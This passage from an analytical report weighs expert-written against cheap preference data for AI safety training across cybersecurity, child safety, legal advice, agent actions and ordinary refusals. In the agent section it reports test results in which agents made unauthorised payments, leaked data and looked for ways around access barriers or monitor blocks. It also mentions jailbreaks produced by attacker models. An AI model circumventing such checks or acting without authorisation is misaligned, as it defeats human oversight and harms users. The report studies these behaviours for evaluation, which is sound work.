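A request to find flaws in a program often reads the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of request from users it has flagged as high-risk. A preference pair that contains only the request and two answers can't teach a model to treat users differently in this way, because the right answer depends on who is asking.

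Lay people judge these answers poorly, but a developer can test them cheaply. A program can run an attack in a closed environment to check whether it works, and other models can generate new jailbreaks. Astra's system card describes tests with prompts from such attacker models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, and Astra still refused at high rates.

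Expert pairs also do badly on two other tests. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI says it uses classifiers and later detection on top of the model's own refusals, and has strengthened these safeguards with every launch since February 2026. A pair written for one launch might therefore be out of date by the next. A realistic rejected answer might also be a working attack, with the same risk of leaks as in biology. Specialists are more useful for setting the boundary and reviewing a sample of borderline cases.

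### Child safety

Preference pairs about requests to sexualise children don't need expert writers, because anyone can recognise these requests and the right answer is always to refuse. Nobody should write realistic rejected answers for these pairs, since producing such material is a crime in many countries.

Conversations with teenagers are harder to judge. A diet plan that suits an adult may be dangerous for a 14-year-old who is hiding an eating disorder. OpenAI has set stricter limits for users it believes to be under 18 and built them into Astra's training. In tests that OpenAI designed and ran itself, Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six areas, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

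Much of the standard is company policy, such as whether a teenager may have a romantic role-play with a chatbot, and specialists can't settle that by writing examples. But a paediatric psychologist can list the signs of an eating disorder that a lay rater would miss. Putting those signs in a rubric costs less than paying the psychologist to write several hundred answers.

### Legal advice

Suppose a tenant shares an eviction notice and asks for help with a letter to the landlord. The model writes a polite, persuasive letter but doesn't mention that the tenant has to reply to the court by Friday. A lay reader may think this is an excellent answer, even though the tenant may miss the deadline and lose their home.

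A housing lawyer would notice the deadline at once, and other local lawyers would agree. But deadlines vary by place and sometimes change. Covering this one area of law with 100 written pairs for each US state would take 5,000 pairs and cost $930,000.

As with medicine doses, the useful behaviour is to ask for missing facts, such as where the tenant lives and whether the notice has a date. A lawyer can put both questions in a rubric that works in every state, and leave the deadlines to a source that someone keeps up to date. The evidence for this is thin. Scale AI's small model did well on legal analysis after training on rubric scores, but Scale AI sells such data, and analysing a case for a lawyer is very different from advising a tenant.

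### The actions of agents

An agent may take dozens of actions in a row, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so a writer can't write out the whole sequence in advance. Someone has to set up a realistic computer system, carry out every step and record the results. If a session has 60 steps at two minutes each, plus half an hour of review, a single usable example costs about $508, and 2,000 of them cost about $1 million.

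The result would also be incomplete. An expert's recording shows what to do when everything has gone well so far. An agent that copies the expert correctly 99% of the time at each step has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 steps without a deviation. Once it deviates, it is in a situation the expert never recorded. If only one of the 60 steps was dangerous, that step also makes up a tiny part of the text in the pair. Liu and colleagues blamed the same kind of dilution for DPO's failure on their infertility cases.

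Simulated workplaces avoid much of this, because the agent makes its own mistakes and a program or another model can detect them. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they occur in training, and gives the agent a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The table shows the share of deliberately tricky workplace tasks that ended in harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak.

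| Model | Without the approval policy | With the approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A page of instructions reduced harmful outcomes by more than half for Sol, the older model, with no new training data. Astra did much better even without the instructions, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to a particular kind of data. In another test with mostly low-stakes barriers, such as a message denying access, Astra still looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

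Experts can contribute most by judging single decisions. OpenAI starts one of its tests just after a monitoring system has blocked an agent's command, then observes what the agent does next. A developer could build preference pairs the same way, by having a system administrator read the record up to the blocked command and choose between two next steps that the model proposed. If that takes five minutes, each comparison would cost about $17.

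### Ordinary refusals and tone

Most people can tell that a chatbot shouldn't help with a burglary, and that it shouldn't lecture someone who asks how to kill a computer process. For judgments like these, cheap data already works well and experts would add little.

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on preference pairs that models had written and judged. This improved safety by 12.41% without a loss of helpfulness, with as little as one-eleventh of the data used by human-supervised methods.

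Cheap synthetic pairs can also extend safety training to new topics. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on labelled pairs about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. With KTO, 35.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were safe. When they instead used synthetic data about violence, with a larger model's answers as the good examples, the figure was 95.5%. Safety was judged by an automatic filter, and these numbers don't measure whether the answers were useful.

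In the same study, synthetic data made models' summaries more alike. Similarity does little harm when models refuse to help with a burglary, but it would be a reason not to use the same method to train their responses to people in crisis.

Large developers also have little left to gain here. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models.

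### Verdicts by task

| Task | Verdict | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal crisis | Written pairs for long conversations, with an expert rubric | Weak for the pairs, moderate for the rubric |
| Psychosis | Written pairs, a few hundred under one policy | Weak: experts often disagree, and no trial isolates the effect of writing |
| Medicine doses | Written pairs that teach the model to ask for missing facts | Weak: a good fit with the tests, but no direct trial |
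| Triage | Expert review, in the form of labels | Weak to moderate: one small trial with one doctor's labels |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Expert rubric or review, with no written harmful answers | Moderate for the hazard, weak for the effect on training |
| Cybersecurity requests | Cheap data, with expert review of borderline cases | Moderate, but mostly from OpenAI's own tests |
| Child safety | Cheap data for clear prohibitions, expert rubric for conversations with teenagers | Weak |
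| Legal advice | Expert rubric | Very weak |
| Actions of agents | Cheap data from simulations, with expert review of single decisions | Moderate, but mostly from OpenAI's own tests |
| Ordinary refusals and tone | Cheap data | Fairly strong: several controlled comparisons |
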